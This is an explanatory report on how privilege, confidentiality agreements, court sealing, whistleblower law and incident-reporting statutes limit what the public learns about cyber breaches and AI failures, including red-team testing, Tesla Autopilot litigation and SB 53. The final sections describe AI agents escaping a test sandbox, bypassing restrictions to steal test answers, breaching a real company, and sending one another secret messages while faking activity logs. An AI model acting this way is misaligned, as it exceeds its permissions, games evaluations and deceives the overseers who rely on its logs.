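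This can keep information from the client's own staff. Technical employees sometimes had to leave a call after answering the lawyers' questions, so they missed the wider discussion of what had gone wrong. Investigators said that managers are less willing to pay for a repair when no outside expert has recommended it in writing. Some advice is also too detailed to pass on by phone. One investigator gave the example of a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block.

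Insurers paid for many of these investigations but usually heard the results by phone. A broker said that lawyers would show insurers slides but would not let them keep copies or take photographs. Most insurers accepted this, partly because they would have to cover the damages if a plaintiff obtained a report and won. One underwriter said that after heavy ransomware losses in 2020, the underwriter's company revised its approach based on the underwriter's own understanding, not "real data".

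Regulators had mixed success in getting information about incidents. One had almost stopped asking for reports, because most of the time nobody had written one. But a state insurance regulator could usually make insurers share information about their own breaches by threatening their licenses.

### Disagreement among the lawyers

Many lawyers denied that any of this did much harm. Most thought clients were just as likely to follow spoken recommendations as written ones, though a sizable minority disagreed. Some said that investigators' recommendations were often boilerplate or advertisements for their other services. The lawyers also had a good reason to keep early theories out of writing, since those theories can be wrong. In one case, a chief executive concluded that attackers had got in through the technology director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the intrusion had begun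 before anyone compromised that machine.

Other lawyers rejected the no-report strategy. One thought a judge would see a missing report as an obvious attempt to hide information from plaintiffs. Another usually asked for written reports, and said refusing to share technical signs of an attack hurt everyone else trying to defend against it.

Schwarcz and colleagues write that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. Woods and colleagues doubt that participants can reliably isolate lawyers' effect on security, partly because people don't like to blame their own profession. They suggest measuring outcomes such as the time needed to contain a breach.

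The same caution applies to the Capital One ruling. Several lawyers said that it changed their practice, and they are well placed to know their own reasons. But other pressures, such as cost, may also have reduced the number of reports. Woods and colleagues found that insurers typically negotiated discounts of about 30% with the investigators on their approved lists, and writing a report adds hours to the bill.

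Schwarcz and colleagues argue that lawyers exaggerate the benefits of secrecy, since most breaches never lead to a lawsuit and few lawsuits reach discovery. They suggest that some law firms may stress the danger of lawsuits to protect their role in the business. This is plausible, but the interviews can't establish the motive. A lawyer might reasonably accept a small loss in many cases to avoid a very large one in a few.

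### Privilege over AI tests

Lawyers are already applying these methods to AI. In red-team testing, testers try to make a system produce harmful or unlawful output. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, advise companies to have outside lawyers conduct the testing or closely manage it. They recommend following Target's example by separating legal tests from business tests and using a different team for each. They say the safest course is to tell regulators and the public nothing about the tests, or as little as possible. They warn that opponents can still question employees about what the tests revealed.

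None of the cybersecurity interviewees endorsed Target's method as a way to gain privilege, and the lawyers considered it costly and unnecessary. It may suit AI testing better, because a company can plan tests months before releasing a product, whereas a firm responding to a break-in has little time to organize a duplicate investigation.

When Eichen and colleagues wrote, no court had ruled directly on privilege for red-team tests. In May 2026, a federal court in California decided a closely related question in *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that helps employers screen job applicants. The plaintiffs allege that its AI tools are more likely to reject people who are Black, disabled or over 40, and they requested the data from Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel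 Beeler ruled the data was privileged. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and the company had not submitted it to a regulator.

The plaintiffs relied on *Upjohn*, arguing that test data consists of facts. Favro, a lawyer and court-appointed special master, explains in *AI Governance* that, in the judge's view, handing over the data might reveal how Workday's lawyers were thinking about the case, because they had chosen it. Favro calls the result striking, and it does stretch privilege a long way, since a test result can be the clearest available fact about how a system behaves.

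The plaintiffs could in theory run their own tests, but they had trouble getting the data for that too. Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday's contracts gave it no right to obtain the data on demand. Some of the customers the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. She encouraged the two sides to agree on a solution. She did order Workday to hand over demographic and compliance records about its own workforce, since it uses the same tools.

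The judge also held that Workday could mention its testing in a public fact sheet without waiving privilege. Maatman and colleagues conclude that companies should put their bias testing under lawyers' direction. If companies follow that advice, more of them may say publicly that they test for bias, while fewer release the results. However, other courts do not have to follow the ruling, and a company whose lawyers were less involved in its tests might lose its claim to privilege.

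Courts have refused to protect some other AI records. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a New York court held in 2025 that a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs was a business document. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither form of privilege covered a criminal defendant's exchanges with an AI chatbot. In Favro's reading, lawyers had little or no part in creating the material in both cases.

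A party can also waive protection by using its tests in court. Music publishers suing Anthropic planned to testify that simple prompts could make its model produce infringing text. The judge ordered them to hand over the prompts and outputs their witnesses had relied on, but let them withhold others their lawyers had written, according to KJK's *Confidentiality, Privilege, and Work Product* (2026).

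There appears to be no ruling yet on whether a company can withhold its investigation of an AI incident, and no interview study of how lawyers shape such investigations. The cybersecurity findings are the closest substitute, and parts of them probably apply. Some of the same firms are involved, including CrowdStrike, which assisted OpenAI's lawyers after the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts that many of the interviewed lawyers would probably have advised against, so the habit of writing nothing down is not universal.

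Plaintiffs may find it harder to learn what an AI company knew before a failure than what a hacked company knew before a breach. Schwarcz and colleagues found that courts rarely let companies withhold security checks done before a breach. When the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold two years of technology audits, for example, a judge called them normal business. But Schwarcz and colleagues noted an exception for assessments whose only purpose is to help a lawyer judge whether a client is obeying the law. Workday's bias tests fit that exception, and many other AI tests might too, because developers often test for output that would be illegal, such as discrimination or copyright infringement.

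### Protecting the analysis and disclosing the facts

Schwarcz and colleagues propose giving companies more secrecy for their analysis of a breach in exchange for less secrecy about the facts. A breach would trigger a new privilege whether or not the company had hired a lawyer. The privilege would cover outside investigators' reports and messages among technical staff, and a company could share this material with insurers, regulators and business partners without waiving protection. Schwarcz and colleagues also suggest barring plaintiffs from using a company's later repairs as evidence that its earlier security was inadequate. A similar rule already covers repairs after physical accidents.

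In return, companies would have to disclose specified facts. One option builds on a 2022 federal law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the government. Those reports must describe the weaknesses attackers used, the defenses in place, and the dates and effects of the attack. Schwarcz and colleagues would extend the duty to all severe incidents. They see a flaw, because the company would still decide what to investigate, and nobody could recover data it had failed to collect. Their more ambitious version would require a separate process to preserve logs, files and copies of disks, which plaintiffs could obtain. Automated tools might turn the raw data into readable reports.

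Plaintiffs would lose useful evidence under this plan. Capital One's customers obtained Mandiant's analysis of how the bank's defenses had failed, and the new privilege would have kept it from them. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that stronger confidentiality would make it harder for consumers and shareholders to win damages. Schwarcz and colleagues take the objection seriously because even the threat of a lawsuit can make companies more careful. Whether disclosure would make up for the loss depends on how useful the disclosed facts would be to someone without a security team. If legislators passed the privilege without the duty to disclose, plaintiffs would be worse off than they are now.

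The plan would still be an improvement where lawyers now prevent anyone from writing a report, since plaintiffs in those cases have no analysis to lose. Woods and colleagues also mention options that need no new privilege. Insurers could ask for written reports on small incidents that are unlikely to end in court, or governments could pay for independent investigations, as the US does for transport accidents.

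In the invented insurance case, the engineer could write frankly about the blank field and send her report to the liability insurer and the vendor. The patients' lawyers would not get the report, but they would receive the date of the March change, the number of affected claims and the agent's logs. An AI version of the rule could also require companies to keep the exact model, instructions and settings in use at the time. An outside expert might then rerun the agent on the same discharge forms and reproduce the mistake, much as Anthropic reran its models to test its explanation.

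Schwarcz and colleagues left testing before an incident out of their proposed privilege because they had found little evidence that fear of disclosure was distorting it, and they worried that a broader privilege would keep too much from plaintiffs and regulators. The Workday ruling shows that an AI company can sometimes withhold its tests under the existing rules. The vendor could reveal everything about the March failure and still withhold a February test that had predicted it, unless the list of facts to disclose included earlier test results.

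## What insiders and lawsuits reveal

If the vendor in the invented case had run a February test that predicted the March failure, some of its employees would know about the test. One of them might tell a regulator, or the patients' lawyers might get the results through discovery unless privilege protected them. Either way, the evidence would come out against the company's wishes, so it could include things no company would volunteer.

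### Contracts that keep insiders quiet

Employment contracts can also contain non-disclosure clauses, and some add a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even when it is an opinion or rests on public facts. An engineer who told a reporter that the vendor "tests its products badly" could break that clause without revealing anything confidential.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, risking nearly $2 million in vested company equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They wrote that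 ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Companies have since taken different positions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, credits Anthropic with publicly renouncing non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. Meta secured an order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director. A British member of parliament said she faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke the order. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily.

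Outside testers get access to unreleased models under agreements between their own employer and the developer. They may learn that a developer published only its favorable results, or set up a test in a way that would understate what the model can do. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that these researchers have no employment contract with the developer, so laws written for employees and contractors may not cover them. A developer that dislikes a tester's findings can also decline to invite the tester back. But an access agreement can also make more information available, as Anthropic's does for METR.

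Silencing people is only one way to control evidence. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe four kinds of practice. The invented vendor could use all of them:

- **Generation:** influencing what research happens. The vendor never tests how its agent reads blank fields.
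- **Visibility:** controlling who sees the results. It runs the test but keeps the result from the health insurer.
- **Credibility:** shaping how far people trust the evidence. It tells the insurer that the test was unrealistic.
- **Acknowledgment:** avoiding recognition of the risk. It calls each wrong denial an isolated error.

Whistleblower protection mainly helps bring existing information to light, since an employee can't report a test that nobody ran. Ezell and Bucknall therefore list it as one of seven policy options, along with better scientific oversight, changes to liability and immunity rules, risk assessments by outsiders, limits on confidentiality, broader legal privileges and mandatory experiments. Schwarcz and colleagues' plan for computer breaches combines limits on confidentiality with broader privilege, although the two sound like opposites. The historical cases show that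 companies outside AI have managed information in these ways, but not how common the practices are in AI.

### What whistleblower law permits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text on FindLaw forbids them to retaliate against certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the state's AI safety rules, or to make or enforce a contract that prevents such reports. Employees may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but the text doesn't mention journalists.

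SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a single incident would have to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents can rely on this part of the law, and it is unclear how many people that includes.

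All employees are protected when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. SB 53 makes some false statements illegal, so an employee of a large developer could now be protected for telling the attorney general that the company had misled the public about catastrophic risks. The protections do not cover contractors or outside evaluators. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

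The employee who approved the March change would get little from SB 53's new protections. Her employer built a product on someone else's model, so it probably isn't a frontier developer, and 400 wrong denials are far below the threshold. If she worked in California, the state's general whistleblower law would protect her report to a regulator, provided she had reasonable cause to believe the denials were illegal. The engineer whom the insurer's lawyers hired is a contractor, so probably neither law would protect her.

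Retaliation is hard to prove, but SB 53 makes proving it somewhat easier. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. However, LawAI notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The company has more to lose from the employee's own lawsuit for damages.

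The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by protecting current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. It would set no minimum number of deaths, and no contract could waive its protections. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass the bill but object that it protects reports of danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond". A company could cite almost any response as a defense. The bill also leaves out staff of independent testing organizations and anyone who goes to the public after official channels fail.

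Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House draft from Representative Obernolte's office, contains its own version. None of these proposals had become law by early August. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

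The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors, suppliers' staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation, as well as employees. It also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of that act, from August 2026 under its original timetable. Because the directive is about breaches of EU law, it offers less protection to an employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

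### How far to trust an insider

An insider is most useful for establishing what people in the company knew and when. The employee at the vendor could say that a colleague had warned in February about blank fields, name who received the warning and tell investigators where to find the message. She is a weaker source on how often the agent failed, because she knows only about the complaints that reached her. Someone who left a year ago may describe a practice the company has since dropped.

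Outsiders also hear more from people who have already left or can afford to lose their jobs, and those people may not have seen the most serious failures. Kokotajlo was willing to risk nearly $2 million, but many of his colleagues may not have been. Gitau and colleagues add that the federal bill doesn't address retaliation through immigration status, which gives employees on work visas a particular reason to keep quiet.

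Motives are often disputed. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies discriminating. An outsider can't tell from these statements why she was fired, but her warning about the product could be right whatever the reason.

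A leaker's motives matter less when the leak includes documents. According to the Future of Life Institute, anonymous insiders at xAI gave Business Insider internal documents and messages about "Project Skippy" in July 2025. xAI had asked more than 200 employees to record videos of their faces to train its Grok model to recognize emotions. The insiders were worried about their own likenesses, but a reader who accepts that the documents are genuine doesn't have to trust the people who leaked them, except about which documents they left out.

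The number of whistleblowers at an AI company is very weak evidence about its safety. The institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which could mean that the company is well run or that its employees are afraid to speak. Its new case for Google involved a former cloud director who had reported his supervisor for being drunk at work, among other things.

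### From complaint to settlement

A lawsuit can force a company to produce records without any employee taking a risk. How much the public sees depends on how far the suit gets. In the invented case, the family's public complaint may be wrong about the cause because their lawyers wrote it before seeing the vendor's records.

Discovery produces better evidence, but a protective order usually limits what lawyers can do with it. Under federal rules, a judge needs only "good cause" to issue one, such as sparing a party annoyance or undue expense, and the two sides often propose the order together. In *Secrecy by Stipulation*, Engstrom et al. found that most federal judges had never rejected a joint request during the study period. In *Contracting for Confidential Discovery*, Endo examined 100 such proposals from January 2018 and concluded that courts regularly approved terms that favored secrecy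 too much.

Documents are harder to keep secret once a lawyer files them with the court. If the family's lawyers attach the agent's logs to a motion, the logs become a judicial record, which the public has a presumed right to read. In most of the country, a company that wants the logs sealed must show a compelling reason, and the judge must explain the decision and black out passages rather than seal the whole document if that would be enough. The exception is the Eleventh Circuit (Florida, Georgia and Alabama), which applies a standard closer to "good cause" to at least some documents.

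If the family settles before anyone files the logs, the logs never become a judicial record. The two sides can agree on the money privately, promise not to discuss it and ask the court to dismiss the case. Counts of sealed settlements miss these agreements because nobody files them, which limits the value of one reassuring statistic. Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, found sealed settlements in less than half of 1% of cases, according to Trial Ad Notes' *sealed settlements study* (2006). Even in those cases, the complaint often remained public.

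A trial reveals the most, because witnesses testify in open court and lawyers show the jury their exhibits.

### How often judges seal records

Until recently, nobody knew how often federal judges agreed to seal documents. For *[Sealed Document]*, Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026) examined dockets from more than 2 million federal civil cases filed between 2005 and 2011. Judges granted about 90% of motions to seal, and dozens of experienced judges granted every one they received. But only about 10% of cases that reached summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide a case without a trial, had at least one sealed document or sealing order (ELS Blog, *Court-Sealed Documents*, 2026).

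A 90% success rate could mean that judges approve anything, or that lawyers ask only when they have a good case. To find out, Engstrom and colleagues read more than 600 orders. Half cited no legal standard. Most of the rest cited the wrong one, typically the lenient test for protective orders, and in most orders the judge sealed entire filings. This is good evidence of careless review, but it doesn't show how many of the records a careful judge would have opened. The cases are also now at least 15 years old.

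These figures cover all kinds of civil cases. For product liability, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, cites a Reuters investigation that found sealed evidence in about half of the 115 biggest cases. The share is probably lower among ordinary cases, which have fewer documents to seal.

Appeals courts accept reasons for sealing court documents that include trade secrets, national security, medical records and children's privacy. They generally reject embarrassment or damage to a company's reputation. In practice, judges often rely on an earlier protective order, a general claim of confidentiality or the fact that nobody objected. In three-quarters of the sealing requests that Engstrom and colleagues identified, nobody opposed the request and the other side didn't expressly support it. Plaintiffs' lawyers have little reason to spend a client's money defending the public's right to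 read documents the lawyers already have. The usual argument for protective orders is that secrecy speeds up discovery, and according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, courts are reluctant to disturb agreements made on that basis.

That argument has some force, since a company that expects publication may fight over every page. But sealing records can harm people outside the case. In 2000 a Remington Model 700 rifle fired as a Montana mother released its safety catch, killing her nine-year-old son, Gus Barber. She said her finger had been nowhere near the trigger. Twelve years earlier and 85 miles away, another Model 700 had shot a boy in both legs. A federal court had sealed the file of his family's lawsuit, which contained evidence that Remington knew of the defect. Gus's father believes that his son might have lived if the file had been open. Nobody can prove that, but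 the seal kept the Barbers from seeing the evidence and acting on it. In 2012 a judge partly granted a request by Gus's father to unseal the file.

Outsiders can make such requests in any federal case, and the party that wants secrecy must then justify it. But outsiders first need to suspect that the file contains something worth reading.

### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed but requires the driver to pay attention. McGee looked away to pick up his phone, and the car ran off the end of the road into a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

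Within moments the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" showing what its cameras had detected. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, as was standard practice. Thadani and Siddiqui describe what happened next in their Washington Post article, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service center, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore he had never switched that computer on. Tesla withdrew his testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

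The plaintiffs' lawyers asked Tesla for the snapshot for years, and Tesla said it didn't have it. In 2024 the lawyers got the computer back from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching it on to see what it held, which could have overwritten the data. Instead they hired a hacker known for recovering data from wrecked Teslas, and in October he found the snapshot within minutes in a copy of the computer's memory. He also found proof that Tesla had received it on the night of the crash.

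Tesla then said the data had been on its servers all along, but a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the central copy. The two accounts seem incompatible. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. The judge did not find sufficient evidence that the failure was intentional, but she made Tesla pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

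Discovery gave the plaintiffs a legal right to the snapshot but no way to check Tesla's answer. They caught the error only because the police still had the hardware. Plaintiffs suing over the invented insurance agent would have no such hardware to examine, since the agent runs on computers the vendor controls. This kind of check may no longer work even for cars, because the hacker says Tesla has since tightened its controls and he couldn't extract the data from a crash today.

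At trial in 2025, jurors watched a video made from the snapshot. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the parked Chevrolet. It had also detected that it was leaving drivable space but did not alert McGee or brake, according to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot from working on such a road and monitored drivers' attention better. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, and said the video proved that an attentive driver could have reacted in time.

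The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. That percentage is a judgment about blame for one crash and doesn't measure how often Autopilot fails. The technical cause is still unclear. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, testified that she didn't know why the car had failed to respond to such an obvious danger.

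Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 快科技 (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). If the court reversed the verdict, the testimony and the video would still be available to researchers.

### What the settled cases leave unknown

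A confidential settlement could have kept this evidence from the public. Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon say that Tesla offered "a lot of money" for one, and that they refused because they wanted people to know what had happened. Tesla declined to comment on the offer. It had already settled at least four similar cases before trial and won two in court.

Tesla has settled several more cases since the verdict. One concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in California in 2023 when his Tesla hit a fire truck at 70 miles an hour. Data from the car showed that Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes. The judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was plausibly misleading and that the family could sue over Elon Musk's claims about it. Tesla blamed the driver for ignoring warnings. It settled in September 2026, before a jury heard the case. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially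 Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) describes the terms as confidential.

Outsiders can learn from the public file that Mendoza Martinez's family blamed Autopilot and that a judge thought some of their claims deserved a trial. The payment is secret, but it would be a poor measure of fault anyway, because a company might pay a great deal just to avoid another verdict like the one in Miami. The loss of technical evidence matters more, because nobody outside the settled cases can tell how many of those cars also detected an obstacle or the edge of the road and kept going. Tesla says it has produced similar crash data in other lawsuits, but probably only the plaintiffs' lawyers have seen it.

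The public trial record in *Benavides* gave investigators a specific failure to check for after a June 2026 crash, in which a Tesla left a quiet street and killed Martha Avila inside her house. Marquette Law School's account compares the crash with the *Benavides* evidence and raises the possibility that the software had again failed to respond to the end of drivable space. That may not be what happened, since a Tesla executive says the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor.

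Trials are also a skewed sample, because a company has the most reason to settle the cases it expects to lose, and a family with medical bills may not be able to refuse the money. The evidence in *Benavides* became public because two families turned down an offer many others would have taken.

### Chatbot lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

Many of the newest suits concern chatbots. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, and that the company also faces more than a dozen private suits. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

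The public can already read these complaints. They may contain more direct evidence than a complaint about a car crash or a denied insurance claim, because a family with access to the user's account can quote the conversations without waiting for discovery. But a complaint will quote the worst exchanges. OpenAI's own tests, its internal warnings and the number of similar conversations would come out only through discovery, and the public would see them only if someone filed them unsealed or used them at trial.

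The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand such records without filing a lawsuit. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

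These demands could reach incidents that no other US rule covers. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company may have no clear duty to publish alarming behavior it finds in testing if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. The FTC has authority over unfair and deceptive practices, which could include hiding known dangers or making false claims about safeguards. Its investigators are therefore likely to compare what a company said in public with what its staff wrote in private.

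The public can't make the same comparison yet. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, documents that companies hand over in response to such demands are exempt from public-records requests. If the agency sues or settles, its complaint or order will normally be public and may describe some of what it found. If it closes the investigation without acting, the documents will probably stay in its files.

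## Mandatory incident reports under AI laws

FTC staff have to suspect a problem before they know which documents to demand. A mandatory reporting law instead requires companies to tell the government about certain failures without being asked. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all passed such laws for AI. None of them clearly required a report of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and the public can't read most of what companies do report.

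### Who must report what

The three state laws require developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". All three define the term in the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
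- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

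The EU's AI Act contains two separate incident-reporting duties. One, in Article 73, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report any "serious incident". A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* lists the four outcomes that qualify as serious incidents: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

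Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds fixed deadlines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 |
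|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same | Serious incident | Serious incident |
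| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who may read it | Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with the Legislature, the Governor, federal officials and state agencies | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | National market regulators, who notify the Commission | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
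| Public-records law | Reports are exempt | State law exempts trade secrets | Article 78 requires officials to keep business secrets | Article 78 applies here too |
| Public summary | Yearly from 2027, combined and without names | Yearly report by the new office | None required | None required |

Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027 with a 72-hour deadline, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*.

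Article 73's start date is uncertain because the EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original rules were due to apply. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028.

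Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter as postponed. Article 73 is not in those sections, but section 1 contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a provider probably has no high-risk system to report on.

No authority appears to have published a count of incident reports yet. California's first yearly summary is due in 2027, and the EU act doesn't require a public tally. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

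When California's summary appears, it could correctly show no incidents for a year in which AI agents broke into several companies. If it shows one or two, readers may be able to work out which developers were involved even without names, because so few companies train frontier models.

The reports can be very short. SB 53 requires the date, a plain description of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A digest by the California Legislature describes a second confidential channel, through which the state receives large developers' summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries could contain more information than an incident report, but they are also exempt from public-records requests.

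### Did the Hugging Face breach count in California?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local that the law was not intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could apply. The breach would have had to meet all of that rule's elements, which Arnold and Llerena went through in July.

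Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents' conduct counted as deception. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions to steal test answers, but the public didn't yet know whether they had tried to hide it. Mission Local reports that METR later found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the case for deception much stronger, although lawyers could still argue about whether an AI agent can intend to deceive.

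The breach also had to happen outside a test designed to bring out the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI's test measured how well models could hack a set target, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it was not designed to test whether the models would attack a real company. Their reading fits the statute's wording better.

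The hardest element to judge is whether catastrophic risk materially increased. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions, and that a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass harm. But one could reasonably argue that the element was met, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that escape control, and the breach was a small example of both. The deception rule also requires only a higher risk of catastrophe, not an actual catastrophe. California's answer is therefore defensible, but an official could have reached the opposite one.

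Timing makes the test harder to apply, because a developer has to decide whether an incident qualifies before anyone has investigated it thoroughly. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause of the breach, so a 15-day deadline would have passed on 3 August, more than three weeks before METR published its findings. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce the information needed to decide whether an incident qualifies, so a law shouldn't require the company to have it before reporting.

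State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state's attorney general has opened his own investigation of the breach, so California may still get the records without a mandatory report.

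### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant to keep its test isolated.

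The Article 55 duty may also not have applied because it begins when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes. Fischer and Presta add that the breach arguably caused none of the four listed outcomes. The Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding.

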